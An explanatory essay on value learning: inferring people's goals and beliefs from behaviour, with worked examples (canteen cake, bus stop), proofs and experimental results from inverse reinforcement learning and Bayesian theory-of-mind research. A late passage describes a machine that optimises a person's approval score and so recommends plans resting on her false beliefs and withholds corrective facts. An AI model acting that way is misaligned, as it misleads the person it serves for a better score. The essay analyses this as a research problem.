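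A machine that accepts the first explanation will bring cake, one that accepts the second will take it away, and one that accepts the third has no reason to do anything. But the three explanations will get identical scores when the designers test them on recordings they held back. Checking an opaque system's predictions can therefore show that it predicts people well, which is enough if it only has to imitate them, but it can't show that the system has inferred the right goal.

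Hardly anyone would believe the perverse explanation, but there are realistic versions of the other two. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex, and ask whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values. The person in the canteen may be trying to lose weight but giving in to temptation. That explanation also predicts that they will choose cake, but it implies that a helpful machine should encourage them to choose the salad.

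### Does a preference for simplicity help?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proved a general version of this result. It assumes that the learner already knows the person's environment and complete policy $\pi$, so the learner can learn nothing more from observation. A "planner" $p$ is a behaviour model that maps a reward function $R$ to a policy. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

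Every possible reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. This ambiguity is worse than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent is assumed to be optimal. In that case, multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and watching the agent in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining doubt. If the agent's rationality is unknown, more environments may not help, because a wrong planner can fit its behaviour in all of them.

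Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then construct three pairs directly from the policy:

- **Reflex:** the planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything.
- **Love of whatever one does:** a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to the action $\pi$ takes in each state and 0 to all others.
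- **Perversity:** a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function $-R_\pi$.

Now take the simplest compatible pair of all, whatever it is. Its program can generate $\pi$, and a few more instructions can turn $\pi$ into any of these three pairs. If those instructions need at most $c$ bits, then for the reflex pair, for example,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le \min_{(p,R)\,:\,p(R)=\pi} K(p,R) + c$$

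where $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns $\pi$. The three are therefore all close to the simplest possible explanation.

The same reasoning applies to the correct explanation. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then applies $p$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Whatever truly explains the behavior of the person in the canteen, another explanation of nearly the same length fits that behavior equally well but reverses all the person's values. A machine that adopted this other explanation would aim for what the person least wants.

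### What the proof leaves open

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the extra instructions are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this assumption seems mild for operations such as reversing a sign.

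More importantly, being close to the simplest explanation may not be enough for the reflex explanation to be favored. If the correct pair were the simplest, even a small $c$ could count heavily against the reflex explanation under a weighting like AIXI's. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore need the correct pair to be much more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this and give mostly qualitative arguments for it.

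One argument is that the correct pair has to contain a lot of information about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete account would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows only that the correct pair is long, and it could still be the shortest program that produces the behaviour, particularly if something like goals and planning actually generates what people do.

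The argument from disagreement is stronger. People can agree about what someone does and still disagree about which parts are rational. In one study, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Separating goals from mistakes thus seems to require information that isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but the long failure to find a simple method is presented only as indicative evidence for it. The problem of reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture. A difference of a few bits might favour one sign over the other, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the sign that matches what the person wants.

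### Assuming a model of human error

Most methods avoid the problem by choosing a behaviour model in advance. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms assume one of three. The person acts optimally, or maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, or is "Boltzmann-rational", which means choosing each action with probability

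$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if they act optimally from then on, and $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose the better option. Suppose someone takes the cake at nine lunches out of ten. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives cake a value $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points, higher than salad. The model excludes the perverse explanation by assuming that better actions are always more likely.

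However, the model infers the same 2.2 points if the person is on a diet and gives in nine times out of ten. It can treat occasional lapses as noise, but it treats a regular mistake as a preference.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated this with a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task. She loses one point by working, and finishing earns her a reward that the model has to infer. Each day of delay reduces that reward slightly, so a rational person would work on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes noisy optimal behaviour assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it after all, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of the reward returned roughly to its starting point.

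A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. But it succeeded because someone had included procrastination among the possible mistakes, just as someone had to think of nests in the example of the cart in the garden. People also make mistakes because of false beliefs, and a learner that models only impatience will misinterpret those.

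### Learning the model of error

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated whether a system could learn people's biases from data, because a wrong guess about them can be harmful. In their example, a graduate student works long nights on a paper after underestimating how long it would take. A system that wrongly attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys those nights, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

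They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map of the environment and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and tried two methods of inferring the planner. The first method is given the person's reward function for some tasks, learns the person's biases from those, and applies them to the rest. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to plan optimally, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they reproduce the person's behaviour.

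The tests used 8,000 demonstrations in randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. The demonstrators were programs. One was optimal and five had biases such as impatience, short-sightedness or overconfidence, and each also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

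| Method | Average over all demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network that learns biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network that starts as an optimal planner, then learns biases and rewards together | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| The same joint learning without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
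| Exact planner in place of the network | 71.9% | 98.1% |

Joint learning without the optimal start fails for the reason the proof suggests. Shah told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI research, that this method finds a planner and a reward that produce the right behaviour together, but the reward means nothing by itself. The rewards in the tests were roughly symmetrical around zero, so pursuing an arbitrary one earned about zero on average.

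Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps, but that using a neural network as a planner loses far more than this gains. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner scored 98.1% and the networks that learned biases scored about 87%. That comparison favors the exact planner, which does not adapt to biases, because the optimal demonstrator has none. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the exact planner scored well below both methods of learning biases. The case for learning biases is therefore somewhat stronger than the paper's conclusion suggests, at least for demonstrators who are biased or noisy.

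The case still concerns simulated agents in small grids. Shah and colleagues also call the assumption of one planner for many tasks very strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. Shah told Filan that he had come to see the Boltzmann model as fairly reasonable, because it gives every action some probability and better actions more. He still expected it to get systematic mistakes wrong.

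### How wrong can the model be?

No behaviour model will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in the worst case it can. For any task with continuous actions, any set of recordings and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose goal the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards.

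The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only in the recorded actions. These are a tiny fraction of all possible actions, so the person and the model are very similar overall, but the learner sees only the actions where they differ. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen by accident.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate. Under certain conditions,

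$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed model, in the situations the person encounters. If $c = 0.5$ and $D = 0.02$, the expected squared error is at most 0.08. Improving the model until $D$ is 0.01 halves this limit.

The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate never makes them prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it sounds like common sense. They also assume that a single reward fits the data best, treating ambiguity as a separate question, so their bound can't help anyone choose between the cake lover and the perverse cake hater.

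In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model of the human improved. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, had wrong expectations about their environment or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to copy the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the estimate of the players' goal steadily improved.

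That is encouraging for narrow tasks, but the unknown goal in these experiments was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so a wrong estimate could only put the pad too far to the left or right. An estimate of a goal with thousands of parts can be wrong in many more ways.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard by requiring the learned reward to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour then tolerates no error in that assumption, while one that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$. In the canteen, doubling $\beta$ would reduce cake's advantage from 2.2 points to 1.1, but cake would still come first.

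This standard treats a trivial error in the ranking the same as a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error, and criticises the measure that Hong and colleagues used. If salad is worth zero, valuing cake at 0.01 or at -0.01 implies opposite choices despite the tiny difference, while valuing it at 1 or at 100 implies the same choice. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Using this distance, they conclude that very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

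The two sets of results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues describe the average damage under favourable conditions, while Skalse and Abate describe what an algorithm can guarantee. Skalse and Abate also object that the log-concavity condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it normally holds. For a system that only imitates, a wrong reward may do little harm if it produces the right behaviour. The worst case matters more for a system that searches hard for plans no person would have considered, because it may well find plans that exploit the error in its reward.

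More recent work makes more realistic assumptions about people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers people's biases from their behaviour, whereas standard methods assume optimal choices plus noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for suboptimal people assume a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. Both could reduce the errors that worry Skalse and Abate, but both still need assumptions about how people turn goals into actions, because Mindermann and Armstrong's proof applies to any method that learns from behaviour alone.

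### Supplying what behaviour leaves out

Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding "normative assumptions", beliefs about people's rewards or planning that observation can't establish. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge others irrational, and they often agree in these judgements. One example is the assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. It rules out the perverse hater of cake, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments it raised the result from 2.6% to 86.4%.

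Nobody can test such an assumption against behaviour in the usual way, so somebody has to choose it. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so an assumption that seems obvious to the designers may not seem obvious to the users. The assumption that people are nearly optimal is also least accurate for difficult tasks, where people would most like a machine to outperform them.

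Another option is to find situations in which the person's goal is already known. Filan described a trick from economics experiments, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be exactly twice as good as one, even if twice the money would not be. This works if people value chances in proportion to their size, but Shah and colleagues include poor judgement of probabilities among the human biases a system might have to learn.

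A less demanding approach is to infer only short-term goals, as in narrow value learning. Christiano accepts that a simple model of error can work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally, but doubts that it can work for designing a city or running a company. The available data also suit short-term goals better. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet services mostly have brief records of many people's behavior, which reveal little about long-term plans. But inferring only short-term goals can work against long-term ones. For example, a canteen robot that infers only what people want at lunchtime will bring cake every day to someone who is trying to lose weight.

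A machine could ask people about their goals. Most would answer honestly, and this might settle the matter, but the machine would have to assume that people mean what they say. That is another normative assumption, though probably one of the better ones. It is needed because an answer is also behaviour, so the complete lookup table of a person's behaviour already includes it. Someone who hated cake but always acted against their own goals would say "I love cake" if that got them more of it. Taking people at their word is less reliable for complicated questions. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values.

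Merker and colleagues combine questions with an explicit assumption about mistakes. Their robot requests new demonstrations of a neglected feature. Standard methods would then pool the old and new demonstrations as if the person had paid equal attention in both. Merker and colleagues instead give the two sets different values of $\beta$ for each feature, so an unprompted demonstration counts for less where the person probably wasn't paying attention. They chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated human feedback. The method therefore depends on how well the simulation represents real people's attention, and also on how much time people are willing to spend giving more demonstrations.

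Finally, a system could keep several candidate goals and act cautiously. This protects it from being confidently wrong, but achieves little if the list of candidates is too broad. Suppose the canteen robot can't tell whether someone loves or hates cake, and has to choose between cake and salad for them. The wrong choice loses the person one point. The best the robot can do in the worst case is to toss a coin, which gives an average loss of half a point either way. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that this holds generally. If every reward function remains possible, then for any policy there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

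Caution works better after normative assumptions have shortened the list of possible explanations. If the remaining possibilities are that the person loves cake or is on a diet, the robot might serve salad with a small slice of cake. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested protecting people's ability to choose whenever their preferences are unclear, even if this predictably satisfies those preferences less well. The robot would put both dishes on the counter and let the person decide. That is safe and respectful, but a person on a diet will probably take the cake again.

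## Can the beliefs a person acts on be learned as well?

People make mistakes because they are wrong about the facts, as well as because they give in to temptation. Suppose a bus company has withdrawn a service, and a woman walks to one of its old stops while a machine with a record of the withdrawal watches her. If the machine treats her as knowing about the withdrawal too, her walk makes little sense as a way to catch a bus, and it becomes fairly likely that she just wants to stand there.

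Taylor rejected methods that assume people plan with the AI's model of the world. The bus stop example is simple enough that we can calculate how much worse the result is under that assumption.

### One walk, two conclusions

Before the walk, the machine gives a 95% chance that the woman wants the bus and a 5% chance that she wants to stand at the stop, perhaps to meet a friend. Whatever she wants, there is a 30% chance that she still believes the old timetable. Her chance of walking to the stop depends on both her goal and her belief:

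| What she wants | Timetable she believes | Probability before the walk | Chance that she walks | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bus | Old | 28.5% | 0.9 | 77% |
| The bus | New | 66.5% | 0.05 | 10% |
| To stand there | Old | 1.5% | 0.9 | 4% |
| To stand there | New | 3.5% | 0.9 | 9% |

A machine that credits her with its own knowledge ignores the possibility that she believes the old timetable. Its estimate that she wants the bus is

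$$\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{0.95\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.9}\approx 51\%$$

A machine that also infers her beliefs uses all four rows:

$$\frac{0.95\times(0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.05)}{0.95\times(0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.05)+0.05\times 0.9}\approx 87\%$$

The walk also raises the probability that she believes the old timetable, from 30% to 81%. The machine that infers her beliefs therefore has a good reason to tell her about the withdrawal, while the other machine has no more reason to tell her than to say nothing.

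More data can increase the error caused by a wrong assumption about what a person believes. Suppose rain makes her turn back halfway, and she sets out again an hour later. If the second walk counts as independent evidence, the machine that assumes she has the same information it does now puts the chance that she wants the bus at only 6%, while the machine that infers her beliefs still puts it at 85%.

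However, somebody has to supply the starting probability of 30%. If the machine had started with a 5% chance that she believed the old timetable, it would have reached 66% after the first walk, not 87%.

### Theory of mind as a calculation

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for people's ability to explain what others do by what they believe and want. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) presents a model in which people understand others' actions by assuming that others plan rationally and working backwards from what they do. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extends this approach to infer beliefs and desires together.

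In their example, Harold crosses campus on a Sunday to a library that turns out to be closed. He probably wants a book and falsely believes the library is open. But he might be almost certain it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is already carrying a book due tomorrow, he may only want the night drop box. A stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, so many combinations of the two explain the same walk.

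Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the calculation for a single action. With $X$ for what the person sees, it is

$$P(B_0,B_1,D,X,S\mid A)\;\propto\; P(A\mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1\mid X,B_0)\;P(X\mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

Read from the right, the model starts with prior probabilities for the person's initial beliefs $B_0$, their desires $D$ and the situation $S$. It then computes what they can see from where they are standing and updates their beliefs to $B_1$ by Bayes' rule. Finally, it predicts the action $A$, with better actions more likely, as in the Boltzmann-rational model. How good an action is depends on the person's beliefs, which may be false.

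They tested the model with animations of a hungry student. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit the campus, which has only two spots for them. When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, though it never appears.

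Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the hidden spot. The table shows how well each model's answers correlated with the average participant's across 73 scenarios, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship:

| Model of the student | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | -0.02 |
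| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from his movements, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that treats the student as all-knowing is like the machine that assumes the woman has all the information it has. Leaving out false beliefs makes the model useless for inferring beliefs, as one would expect, but also worse at inferring desires. In 2011, Baker and colleagues had found correlations of 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. The two studies used the same number of animations and participants, so they may not be independent.

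Beliefs are harder to infer than desires. In an example from the 2011 paper, a thirsty person reaches for a glass. Her reach shows that she wants to drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass. Movement cues predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model did, which weakens the case for the model. However, the cues needed ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, and they did worst on desires.

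In a second experiment, participants saw only the route of someone looking for a favourite food cart and had to work out where three carts were. The full model's correlation was 0.91, against 0.63 for the model of an all-knowing person and 0.61 for movement cues. So a machine with a good model of people's beliefs could learn about the world by watching people who can see more of it.

All these correlations measure agreement with human observers. The student was an animated triangle with no actual beliefs or desires, so the experiments can't show how often the participants or the model would be right about a real student. Both may also be wrong in the same way, for example by overestimating how rational people are. The 2017 analysis left out five animations in which no combination of beliefs and desires made the student's route rational, and real recordings will contain many such cases.

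### What the model has to assume

The calculation works because the designers fix most of it in advance. They assume that:

- the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, or nearly always does
- he updates his beliefs rationally
- his desires stay the same during the walk
- each step has a small cost
- his possible beliefs are probabilities over a short list of truck arrangements

The list of truck arrangements matters most for an opaque reasoner. The student may be wrong about where the Mexican truck is, but the model assumes he knows that there are trucks, parking spots and a building. A programmer wrote this ontology, and the model infers which of its states the student thinks he is in. Inferring the whole of Taylor's $\Omega_H$ would be a much larger task.

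### Temptation or ignorance?

A bad choice may also have an explanation other than a false belief. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines false beliefs with hyperbolic discounting in one model. The model divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1+kd$, so with $k=1$ a reward two steps away counts for a third of its full value. A "naive" person doesn't foresee that a temptation will grow stronger as it gets closer, while a "sophisticated" person does and plans around it.

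The model describes a person by their preferences, initial beliefs, degree of discounting, amount of random error, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or do not discount. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer all of these together.

In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café and so avoids passing a doughnut shop. A noodle shop on the way is closed. The person may be avoiding temptation, may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure, or may have chosen the route more or less at random. Inferences about the person's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. The route is good evidence that they like noodles if they were confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

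Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words and 31 people to explain a route that headed for the café but ended at a doughnut shop. For each route, the model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations. Explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences scored higher than those based on temptation, because temptation explains the routes only if the values of the café and the doughnuts are in a narrow range.

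In a further test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Counting choices suggests a preference for doughnuts, as did a version of the model that left out temptation. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 participants, 54% agreed, with a reported margin of ±7 percentage points. That range includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. Evans and colleagues also want alternatives to human judgement as the standard for such algorithms, because people can misread each other.

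The method's main practical advantage is that it keeps several explanations open. After watching the detour, a machine could ask whether the person knew that the noodle shop was closed. That question is easier to answer than a general one about their preferences, and the answer would rule out a group of explanations.

### Mistaken physics

People can know where everything is and still misjudge what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer these mistaken rules, called internal dynamics. Their assumption is that someone who acts badly in the real world may be acting almost perfectly for the world they imagine:

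$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=E_{s'\sim T}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Standard inverse reinforcement learning takes $T$, the probabilities of each next state $s'$, from the real world and infers the reward $R$. Reddy and colleagues instead start with tasks whose rewards they already know, record the person doing them, and search for the $T$ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They can then use that $T$ to interpret what the person does on new tasks.

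Knowing the rewards isn't enough to work out a person's beliefs from a single training task, because any action looks sensible if the person is assumed to believe that every button leads straight to the target. The researchers therefore use several tasks with different targets, so that one set of imagined rules has to explain behaviour on all of them. They also try restricting the imagined effects of an action to effects that some action could really have.

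One simulated user steered a moving dot but believed that inertia did not exist, so the user kept overshooting the target and sometimes sent the dot off the screen. From 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks, the algorithm recovered the user's belief that the arrow keys set the dot's velocity, when they really set its acceleration. In a separate grid world, the simulated user had mixed up the direction buttons. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover this user's reward, but it succeeded when given the inferred beliefs about the buttons. A method that learned the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

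Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with known rewards. A slower version of the game best explained the recordings, as if the players underestimated how fast things would happen. To help them, the system worked out where a player's command would have taken the craft in the slow version, then chose the command that would come closest to that result in the real game.

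Players landed significantly more often with this help and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, which helped them keep the craft stable.

It is less clear that the players believed the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know the real rules may still plan with simpler ones, because planning with the real ones takes too much effort. A slower version of the game might also fit the recordings because people have limited reaction times. This hardly matters for steering a spacecraft, since the correction worked, but it would matter at the bus stop, because telling someone about a withdrawn service helps only if they didn't know.

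To learn beliefs before goals, the machine needs tasks in which the goal is known. For the bus, that might mean watching the woman on mornings when she has told the machine that she is going to work. Learning both at once runs into the ambiguity between goals and behaviour models that Mindermann and Armstrong described, and Reddy and colleagues cite that result to explain why the combined method performed poorly. Their models of continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than a model of a person's full picture of the world would have, and they expect larger models to need better safeguards against wrong answers that fit the data.

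### When people find out

The woman at the stop will presumably read the notice and learn that the service has ended. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) examines what happens when a machine ignores this kind of learning. The study simulated people finding their way around a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. When the machine treated the behaviour of a person who was still learning as fixed, it assigned the correct reward function a probability barely above 4%, even after about 180 demonstrations.

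A learner can reveal more than someone whose behaviour is fixed, if the learner is modelled correctly. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who has just received an apple may press the same button again if they like apples, or try the other if they prefer bananas. Giles and Chan found that modelling the person as a learner usually helped, even with the wrong settings for how they learn.

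Suppose the woman reads the notice and stays at home the next morning. She now knows the new timetable, so staying at home has a probability of 0.95 if she wants the bus and 0.1 if she wants to stand at the stop. The machine's estimate that she wants the bus rises from 87% to 98%. The change in her behaviour is easy to interpret because the machine's model of her beliefs now includes the new timetable.

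*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) also connects these inferences to language. It models how people jointly infer a coherent set of goals, beliefs and plans that explains someone's actions, and uses this model to give meaning to statements about what another person thinks or knows. This could make an inferred belief easier to check, because a machine could say "she thinks the bus still runs" and a person could correct it. It would still depend on a shared vocabulary, because the machine could not describe a belief for which it has no equivalent.

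### How much can behaviour reveal?

The methods above choose from a limited set of possible beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can conclude if the agent could have any world model that fits the data. They have AI systems in mind, but their results don't depend on how an agent thinks, as long as some causal model accounts for its behaviour. The results should therefore apply to people who meet the assumptions.

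These assumptions favour the observer, who sees the agent's decisions and their consequences and knows the agent's utility. The agent chooses whatever it expects to be best. It is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. The woman at the bus stop isn't grounded, because she is wrong about what walking there will achieve.

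In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. The system then moves to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients were already at that level. Treatment B worked for all of them and treatment A for half. None of the other 60% was ever at that level, so the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment while taking the drug. The system's model could predict anything for them:

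- B could work for between 40% of all patients (if it fails for everyone in the unknown group) and 100%.
- A could work for between 20% and 80%.

The system's preference for B over A, measured as the difference in expected success, can therefore be anywhere from $0.4-0.8=-0.4$ to $1-0.2=0.8$. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the original data equally well but recommend opposite treatments. Watching the system longer in the original environment wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of what happens there.

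They also calculate the range under other assumptions. Without any data, it would run from -1 to 1:

| What the observer knows | Lowest preference for B | Highest preference for B |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the system is grounded | -0.4 | 0.8 |
| The same, but the system's beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | -0.55 | 0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the system pursues a proxy for health that is present in at least 90% of healthy cases | -0.64 | 0.82 |
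| No drug, but the patients are older and 90% of them are at that blood pressure, for unknown reasons | -0.55 | 1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | -1 | 1 |

Every range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment in any of these cases. With an unspecified change, the data provide no information about the choice at all, and Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the data are. (The figures for older patients come from a looser calculation, so the real range may be narrower.)

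An observer can't infer some of the system's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the original environment. For example, one kind of fairness depends on whether the system thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues show that perfect fairness in this sense is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the system intends to be unfair. The observer also can't conclude that it is close to fair.

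The results are less discouraging when the observer has watched the agent in several environments or knows which variables affect which others, since either can narrow the range. If nearly all the original patients had been at the drug's blood pressure, the unknown group would also have been too small to make much difference. An agent's behaviour is therefore a reasonable guide to what it will do in circumstances close to familiar ones.

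An observer who must also infer a person's goals knows less than the observer in this example, so the range is at least as wide on the same data. Methods such as those of Baker and Evans get definite answers by adding assumptions about which beliefs are possible or likely. Those assumptions may be good, but recordings of behaviour can't confirm all of them.

### Scoring plans by what people believe

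Suppose a machine has nevertheless learned the woman's world model accurately, including her belief in the old timetable, and has also learned that she has a hospital appointment at ten. It could use her model to score possible plans in terms she understands, such as buses, trains and arriving on time. This is planning within the human's ontology, so nobody has to find the concept "hospital" in the machine's own model.

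The machine compares two plans. She could walk five minutes to the old stop and take the bus, or walk twenty minutes to the station and take a train. According to her model, the bus gives her a 95% chance of arriving on time and the train 85%, so the machine recommends the bus. But that bus no longer runs, so her real chance of arriving on time is zero. The machine's own model may well contain that information, but the recommendation uses only her model.

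The designers' usual test won't reveal this problem. If they describe both plans to the woman and ask which she prefers, she will choose the bus, as the machine predicted, even though that plan is useless.

A more powerful search can make the problem worse. Suppose one plan in a hundred relies on a false belief that makes it look certain to succeed, while no sound plan scores above 90%. A machine that picks the highest-scoring of ten random plans has about a 10% chance of picking a flawed one, and a machine that picks from a thousand almost certainly will. The satisfiability puzzle from Taylor's proposal avoids this problem, however many candidates the machine tries, because people's beliefs about what counts as a solution are correct.

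The obvious remedy is to tell her the bus service has ended and ask again. She knows what a withdrawn bus service is, so she will immediately prefer the train. But telling her would not help a machine whose only objective is a high score from her, because the highest score a plan can get would fall from 95% to 85%. The designers would have to make informing her part of the goal, or score plans by what she would think after learning the relevant facts. The machine would then have to decide which facts are relevant and explain them in words she understands.

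The machine could also take only the goal from her model and use its own forecasts to achieve it. Reddy and colleagues' system similarly infers where a player wants the spacecraft to go, then finds the command that will really take it there. That works because the player's model and the real game describe the craft by the same positions and velocities. The hospital plan would also work if both models contained something recognisable as "at the hospital by ten". If the machine's model contains only unlabelled numbers, her goal has to be translated into those numbers before the machine can send her to the train.

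## Does a system trained to act like people also reason like them?

That translation would be much easier if the machine already represented the world in terms of buses and hospitals. It might, because its designers trained it on what people say and do. If the best way to predict people is to reason as they do, a good imitator should contain human concepts and become easier to interpret as its imitation improves.

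Language models are the largest test of this idea so far. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. It learns to imitate them well enough to discuss timetables and hospital appointments in ordinary words. But the model is also a network of billions of unlabelled numbers, and we can infer little from its fluency about what those numbers do.

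### Many computations, one output

Training changes a model's internal computation until the outputs match the data, but every computation that produces the same outputs gets the same score. For example, two programs might add numbers between 0 and 99 in different ways. One adds the units, carries and then adds the tens, as children learn to do at school. The other looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. Both give the same answers for those numbers, so a test of their outputs can distinguish them only by using sums outside the table, such as 136 plus 259.

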